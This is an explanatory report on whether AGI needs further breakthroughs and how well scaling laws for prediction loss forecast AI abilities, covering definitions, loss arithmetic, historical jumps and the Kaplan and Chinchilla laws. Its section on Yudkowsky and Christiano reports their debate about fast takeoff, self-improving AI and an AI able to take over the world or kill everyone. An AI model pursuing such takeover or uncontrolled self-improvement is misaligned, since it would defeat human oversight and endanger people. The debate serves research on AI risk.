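# How many breakthroughs remain before AGI, and how well scaling next-token prediction forecasts progress

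## AGI, next-token prediction and the two questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The systems now discussed as steps towards it are mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a fragment of text) from a very large body of writing and then go through further training that makes them useful. Developers can measure how good the predictions are, and the predictions have improved as companies have trained models with more computing power and better methods. The first question is whether present methods, with enough resources, will lead to AGI or whether one or more breakthroughs are still needed. The second is how well the measured improvement in prediction forecasts what AI systems will be able to do. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as if it did.

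### What counts as AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work.

Current definitions differ mostly in what they would test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. Both score zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new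 things and remember them. The definition leaves out physical skills and makes no prediction about jobs.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Informed people can disagree about whether a particular model meets this definition. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits, the AI policy writer Dean Ball held that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, while Cotra and others disagreed.

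François Chollet, an AI researcher, focuses on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without any general capacity to reason. A system could therefore pass many tests and still not count as AGI by his standard.

Definitions of AGI also differ in the level of performance they require. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Beating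 the median adult on all ten is a much weaker result than reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all of these definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general. That is a fair complaint about the word "general", but it doesn't settle whether machines will match people, which is what most of the debate is about.

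The number of ideas still missing depends on how AGI is defined. A model that cannot form lasting memories falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, however well it does elsewhere. An employer might find the same model good enough if it can consult a file of notes.

### What counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough here means a change of method that produces an ability that scaling up the old method would not have produced at a feasible cost. The test is to estimate how much more computing power and data the old method would have needed to produce the same ability. If a somewhat larger budget would have been enough, the change was an efficiency gain. If the old method would have needed more than any company could afford, or would have failed at any scale, the change was a breakthrough.

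Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, predicts text almost exactly as well as its GPT-4o. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Anthropic's figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, predicts text better than either but scores only 137. The change of method raised the score more than the extra scale did, so there is a good case that o1 passes. However, a still larger GPT-4.5 might have reached 142.5, and the verdict would then depend on whether anyone could have afforded it.

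*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of working out how much computer code to put in the training text. This can bring real gains, but a single adjustment of this kind would normally fail the test, because a bigger training run could produce much the same improvement.

The weakest part of the definition is the word "feasible". A tenfold efficiency gain is a breakthrough for a company that can't buy ten times the chips, but only a convenience for one that can. Small gains also compound, so ten successive improvements of 26% make a roughly tenfold gain, though none would look like a breakthrough on its own.

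This is one reason people who count breakthroughs disagree. Another is that their lists differ in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* names six landmark dates in the development of today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer (the network design behind current models) in 2017 to chain of thought in 2024. A more detailed list could double the total by including the shortcuts between layers that made very deep networks trainable around 2015 and other advances of similar size.

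Some people count missing abilities instead of methods. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six, including hierarchical planning, continual learning and reliability. A single ability might take three new methods, but one method might also supply all six, so a long list of gaps may require very few breakthroughs. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect "business-as-usual research and engineering" to close most of the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues measured (Khoja co-authored their definition of AGI).

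### Loss and perplexity by hand

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token on the list.

Training starts from a network whose internal numbers, its parameters or weights, are random. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the cycle: the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, a formula scores the predictions, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to nudge every weight so that the true text becomes a little more probable. The score is the loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is

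$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the model sees a start marker before the first, and that it gives the true words these (invented) probabilities:

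| True next word | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The last column adds up to 9.21, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.303. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here *e*<sup>2.303</sup> = 10. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. If further training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss would fall to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. The loss could never fall to zero on ordinary text, because nothing in "I really like" determines whether chocolate or cheese comes next.

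The same sum measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, each entry in the last column is the number of bits needed to encode that word for a reader who has the same model. The four words take 13.3 bits in total, compared with about 66 if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely at every step. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

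OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This gives a perplexity of *e*<sup>0.91</sup> ≈ 2.48, so GPT-4 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the right tokens was about 40%. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase. Code is more predictable than conversation about sweets, which partly explains why this result is far better than the one in the chocolate example.

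A loss figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Anthropic's published losses start at 0.313, for its first Claude model of March 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI score their models on different texts, so this figure doesn't mean that Claude 1 predicted text better than every model OpenAI has built. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the way a model splits text into tokens also matters, because longer tokens are fewer and harder to guess.

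### Two stages of training, and what they cost

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, is next-token prediction on a very large corpus. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

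Published loss curves cover only the first stage. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. This is why GPT-4o and o1 can have the same loss but very different scores.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pretraining, it grows in proportion to model size times the amount of text. For scale, according to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

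### Power laws and loops

Loss tends to fall as a power law in training compute. In the simplest form, loss = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is training compute, *a* is a constant and *b*, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. This is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) shows such a line over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

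The line is dependable, but moving along it takes large increases in compute. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, about a million. More elaborate scaling laws treat model size and data separately and add a floor for the part of text that nobody could predict.

A power law of this kind describes one method as it scales up, usually one that uses a network without loops. In a standard transformer, information passes through each layer once, so every token gets the same number of steps, whether it is easy or hard. A looped network sends its internal state back through the same layers, which adds steps of computation without adding parameters.

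Ordinary language models do have a kind of loop when they write, since each token they produce becomes part of the next input. The loop is narrow because a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. Some form of wider loop may be one of the ideas still missing for AGI.

### Why the two questions come apart

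A model's loss can fall smoothly even if an idea needed for AGI is still missing, because loss doesn't measure every ability. For example, scoring a model's predictions with its weights frozen can't show whether it forms lasting memories. GPT-5's total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale was double GPT-4's, although pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage.

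Other abilities may change the loss too little to notice. For example, a proof of 1,000 tokens might depend on one of them. If a better model raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, it goes from nearly always missing the step to usually finding it, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Plotting loss against compute, with the method held fixed, shows the effect of scale alone. If loss is plotted against calendar date instead, the curve also includes every improvement in method, so it can look smooth because researchers kept finding better methods. OpenAI's published graph uses calendar dates, and Raschka would like to see it redrawn against training compute.

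The curve is still useful even if an idea is missing. A system with no lasting memory can get much better at mathematics or at breaking into computers, and people have reason to want warning of that whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. Kaplan has several objections to using loss to set a limit on AI development, but he still considers loss a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

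Forecasting abilities from compute takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to abilities, and the power law covers only the first. On the second, Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looks for a relation after the fact, using 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. The loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss was informative for these models but left out much of their progress, since at a fixed loss the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved. The data cover 18 months, and the relation may differ at the leading companies.

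Both questions have answers that come in degrees. Treating each as a yes or no gives four combinations:

| | Loss is a good guide to abilities | Loss is a poor guide to abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **No idea is missing** | Extend the curve to the level that AGI requires. The uncertainty is mainly about money, chips and data. | Present methods lead to AGI, but the curve gives no date. Forecast from direct tests of ability, and expect surprises both ways. |
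| **One or more ideas are missing** | Use the curve for abilities that present methods can reach. Estimate the wait for the missing ideas separately. | The curve settles neither the date of AGI nor the abilities that come before it. Rely on direct tests and the record of past discoveries, with wide margins. |

The lower left combination is the easiest to overlook. In that world, AI systems improve as the curve predicts and do increasingly impressive work, but are still not AGI. Someone sceptical that scaling leads to AGI and someone who forecasts progress from the curve can therefore both be right.

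This is also where the number of missing ideas matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that each missing idea has a constant chance of being found in any year, with an average wait of four years. Finding three ideas would then take twelve years on average if researchers can only find them one after another, but a little over seven if they can look for all three at the same time. If AI systems speed up the search, these waits shrink, and the curve becomes relevant to the date of AGI.

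## 1956–2021: new ideas, more computing power and the dispute over jumps

People in the field have disagreed since the 1950s about whether AI is mainly short of ideas or of computing power. Its founders thought it was mainly short of ideas. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months on the subject in the summer of 1956. They accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those machines.

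The proposal's four authors expected "a significant advance" that summer on at least one problem from a list that included using language, forming abstractions and self-improvement. They did not promise to solve AI in one summer, although the proposal has a reputation for doing so. They were still optimistic, given that the event turned out to be what the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) calls a "rolling workshop".

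McCarthy later joked that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins", two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 times the funding of the Manhattan Project, according to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The article dates the remark to 1978 but doesn't cite a talk, interview or paper as its source, so neither the date nor the exact wording is certain. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace (2020) in *Discontinuous progress in history*, so McCarthy's funding figure comes to about $7 billion.

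AI lost much of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding shrank. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also cut back in the mid-1970s. Investment returned with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrating their products at the field's 1984 convention. By the early 1990s much of the market for expert systems had collapsed.

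One of Lighthill's main complaints was that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers could have concluded that they needed a better idea or a much faster computer, and the funding collapses don't show which they needed.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers have consistently overrated what they can achieve by building their own knowledge into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the most effective methods of the previous 70 years were general ones that exploit more computation, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a researcher on a two-year project can afford only twice as much by the end, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. After twenty years the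 same money buys about a thousand times as much computation, and a general method that can use all of it performs better.

His examples come from four fields:

| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, used to avoid search | Search, plus learning from games the program played against itself |
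| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep neural networks |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and other hand-designed features | Deep neural networks trained on images |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). An obvious objection to Sutton's argument is that the entries in the right-hand column were all ideas too, and that the extra computing power would have been of little use without them.

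Chess shows how much computation one idea can save. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35<sup>8</sup> positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning, a technique that McCarthy was among the first to propose, skips lines of play that can't change the decision. At its best, it finds the same move after examining about 2 × 35<sup>4</sup> positions, or 3 million. This reduces the work by a factor of about 750,000, equivalent to nearly 40 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. Real programs don't prune perfectly, so they save less, but nobody in the 1950s could have bought anything like that much extra computing power. Pruning was therefore a breakthrough in this report's sense. Even so, hardware had to improve for decades before IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second,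 could beat Kasparov.

Sutton wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and to leave out their own theories of space, objects or other minds. Researchers still have to find those meta-methods. The Bitter Lesson is a claim about which kind of idea works best, and it could be true even if AGI needs several more ideas of that kind.

Later evidence has the same limitation. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising training worked better than improvements designed specifically for that field. That supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but people had to invent the stabilising techniques too. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) argues in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that search and learning have succeeded on problems that suit them, and that nobody knows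 how far that set of problems extends.

### AlexNet

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, illustrates how hard it is to separate ideas from computing power. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's top five guesses. The best entry got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% wrong in 2011, while AlexNet got 16.4% wrong in 2012.

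Supporters of scale can point out that AlexNet's basic design was old. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Such networks, like the early recurrent networks, dated from the 1980s. But researchers now had 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on, and graphics chips fast enough to do it in about a week. Supporters of ideas can reply that convolution builds in human knowledge, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. AlexNet also used newer techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it didn't just memorise the examples.

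Whether AlexNet was a breakthrough depends on which earlier method it is compared with. It used a different method from the hand-designed features that won in 2011 and suddenly improved on their results, but it was mostly a much bigger version of the convolutional networks of the 1980s.

AlexNet's improvement was also closer to the trend than its reputation suggests. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, that second drop would have taken about four years, so the result came roughly three years early. However, the trend is based on only two earlier contests, which is very little evidence.

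### Jumps in other technologies

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, used the same kind of calculation to look for jumps throughout the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, defines the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress came early:

$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{previous value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the previous value}$$

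Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. Where past progress was exponential, the group extrapolated an exponential instead of a straight line. It counted a jump of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall well outside it.

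The group examined 38 trends in 21 case studies (Grace's own post has 37). Twelve contained at least one large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. On average, large, robust jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend. The researchers had picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Neither AlexNet nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 amounted to a jump of even ten years.

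Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect a new idea to cause a jump. Grace reports that over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on newly discovered physics, but also on the Manhattan Project's budget. It isn't clear that they were a jump in explosive power per dollar.

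The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different kind of jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly all the way. The first plane to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. AI could produce a jump of this kind without any breakthrough, if steady improvement made a system reliable enough to work alone.

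AI Impacts thinks a jump is unlikely by default for AGI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments that AGI is a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so". However, its count of past jumps leaves out cases where a measure first rises from zero. That omission is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks AGI will be more like the first aeroplane than a faster one.

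### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky does think so. His best-known opponent on this question is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues for a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest growth in the modern world economy so far.

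Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to build. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be enormously valuable. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone would have had good reason to spend half as much six months earlier on one that could only transform the economy. Investors would therefore pay for each intermediate step.

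Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in an online chat on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have a proportionate effect. He argued that a system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still do little. As an example, he asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled 10% as many transactions.

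Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the chain reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations almost nothing remains. With 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Yudkowsky expects something similar once AI systems can improve themselves. Christiano answered that AI would first be mediocre at improving AI. It might double the speed of research, then double it again six months later and again three months after that, and people would see this happening.

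They also disagreed about what to learn from human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily have missed small changes that would have made them much better at it. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would look for such changes. On his view, the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects what evolution was optimising for and is little evidence about intelligence itself. Yudkowsky thought it still showed that a small change in design can produce a very general ability. He's right that such designs exist, but we can't infer from this whether AI companies would stumble on one suddenly.

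The most important disagreement for counting breakthroughs was about where the missing ideas are. Christiano thought that big jumps happen in neglected areas. He attributed the sudden improvement in Go programs to DeepMind putting a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on, though in a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky he said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating that jump. He thought AI as a whole was already too crowded for such jumps, and he expected it to become much more crowded. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, which is more each year than the whole of McCarthy's 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

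Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from outside the areas that attract the most investment, as the Wright brothers' plane did. A small team can find the crucial idea even when the rest of the field has spent trillions of dollars. His argument seems stronger than Christiano's if AGI needs an idea that almost nobody is working on. If AGI needs improvements to methods that every large company already uses, Christiano's argument is stronger, because rivals would probably find and sell weaker versions first.

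### What each was willing to predict

Christiano was much readier than Yudkowsky to give numbers. He expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, to rise quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or if it had leapt ahead in two. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe, while Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone. Both noticed that Yudkowsky could win a bet on this, his most distinctive prediction, only when the world ended.

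Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely but put the chance of a fast one at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

They eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. A gold medal would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement over Christiano's (one bit of evidence), while a failure would shift them the other way by only about 10%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

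Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about an unfamiliar field. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so the result is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment.

Christiano also asked whether curves of prediction loss against model size would look distinctive as AI approached the "real core of generality" that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had made such curves jump. Christiano said not really, though he had only one graph in mind. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might not produce a big jump on existing tasks. It might instead improve much faster with scale on some task that few people were watching yet, in which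 case a smooth curve on the familiar tasks would give no warning.

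## 2017–2022: scaling laws for prediction loss

The smooth curves that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021 were scaling laws. A company can usually afford to train a very large model only once. Scaling laws let it use cheaper runs to estimate beforehand how big to make the model and how well it will predict text.

Suppose a team trains models with 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations and gets losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18 (invented figures). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, so the points follow a power law with an exponent of 0.05, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the line continues, a model trained with 10<sup>21</sup> operations will reach a loss of 2.83, and the team can train that model to check. Each point should be the best result anyone could get for that much compute, which is hard to find because it requires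 trying many model sizes and training settings.

### Straight lines in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for such lines at the Chinese company Baidu, using about 50 years of GPU time. They cut large datasets into pieces that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), searched for the model that did best with each piece, and scored the winners on the same held-out examples. In every field they tried, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The last column below follows from their exponents:

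| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the loss or error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Images, one guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Images, five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |

Most theories of the time predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, meaning that halving the error would require four times or twice as much data, respectively. The exponent for language was far lower.

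The Baidu team also found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had almost identical exponents. A better training algorithm for the character models cut the loss by about 5% at every scale.

With a line this shallow, a 5% cut in loss is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. A method that lowers the line without changing its slope is equivalent to the same multiple of data at every scale, so it is an efficiency gain. A method that made the line steeper would help more as scale increased, and could become a breakthrough. Hestness and colleagues had not yet found one.

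### The transformer

Their language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary of everything so far from each step to the next. Step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished, which wastes chips that are good at doing thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper from Google, removed this bottleneck by introducing the transformer. At each position, a transformer uses an operation called attention to draw directly on all the earlier tokens, weighting each by its relevance. The whole text is already known during training, so the network can compute its predictions for every position in parallel.

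A drawback of attention is that it takes more computation as texts get longer, because the model has to compare each token with every earlier one. Dropping recurrence also removed the internal loop, which some researchers now want to restore.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks. The two did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but LSTMs fell behind on later ones, where there was more context to use. The transformer was arguably a breakthrough because it used long contexts better and made huge training runs practical. The comparison doesn't show how much extra compute an LSTM would have needed to catch up.

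### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three formulas for the loss *L*, each of which applies when nothing else is holding the model back:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

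Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations each). The loss fell by 16% with ten times the parameters, by 20% with ten times the data, and by 11% with ten times the compute when that compute was divided as well as possible between parameters and data. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

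Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes four more operations. A team with ten times the compute must therefore decide how to split it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about five times bigger and using only twice as much data.

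This looks odd, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because data has the larger exponent. Another formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, for loss during training, explains it. The part of the loss that comes from stopping early shrinks quickly, with an exponent of 0.76 in the number of training steps, while the part that comes from the model's size shrinks with an exponent of only 0.077. After a fairly short run, most of the remaining loss is due to size. They concluded that teams should train very large models and stop when the loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

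Kaplan and colleagues also found that if data grows as slowly as they recommended, their compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than their data formula allows. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail by that point, and wondered whether models would by then have learned everything reliable that text could teach them.

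### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI tested the trend within months. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and plotted their loss alongside that of six tiny models. The loss followed the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

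That forecast could have failed. Other researchers had recently argued that making models larger was yielding diminishing returns, because doubling the size of a model had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 8 points, and by 18 when its prompt included worked examples. But Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether a smaller model with more data would have done better.

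Also in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew a much bigger conclusion in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that a simple, general network would develop increasingly sophisticated abilities if people kept making it larger and training it on more data. In Branwen's account, a model first lowers its loss by learning spelling and grammar. The remaining errors are in places where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or a character's beliefs, so the model can keep improving only by learning to reason.

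On this view, AGI might need no further breakthroughs. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" says that general methods win in the end, and Branwen went further and suggested that the field might already have the one it needed. The argument gives good reason to take prediction seriously as a training goal, but it went well beyond the evidence. The curves showed that loss had fallen smoothly so far. They didn't show that it would keep falling until only reasoning could lower it further, or that training would produce reasoning at an affordable cost. Kaplan and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

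### Chinchilla

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gave the first sign that the power law might not hold for larger models. Models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but the largest, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, did noticeably worse than the line predicted. Either the power law was failing at that size or Gopher hadn't had enough training.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that too little training was at least a large part of the problem. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed the compute and varied the size, which gives a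 U-shaped loss curve with the best model at the bottom. Both methods implied that size and data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times bigger and trained on 3.2 times the data.

Their remaining method was to fit a single formula to all the results:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is a floor, usually written *E*. The other two are the penalties for having a limited model and limited data. DeepMind tested the advice with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

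$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, allows about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties for finite model size and data shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. Gopher had four times Chinchilla's parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. The last term, the penalty for too little data, accounts for most of Gopher's avoidable loss.

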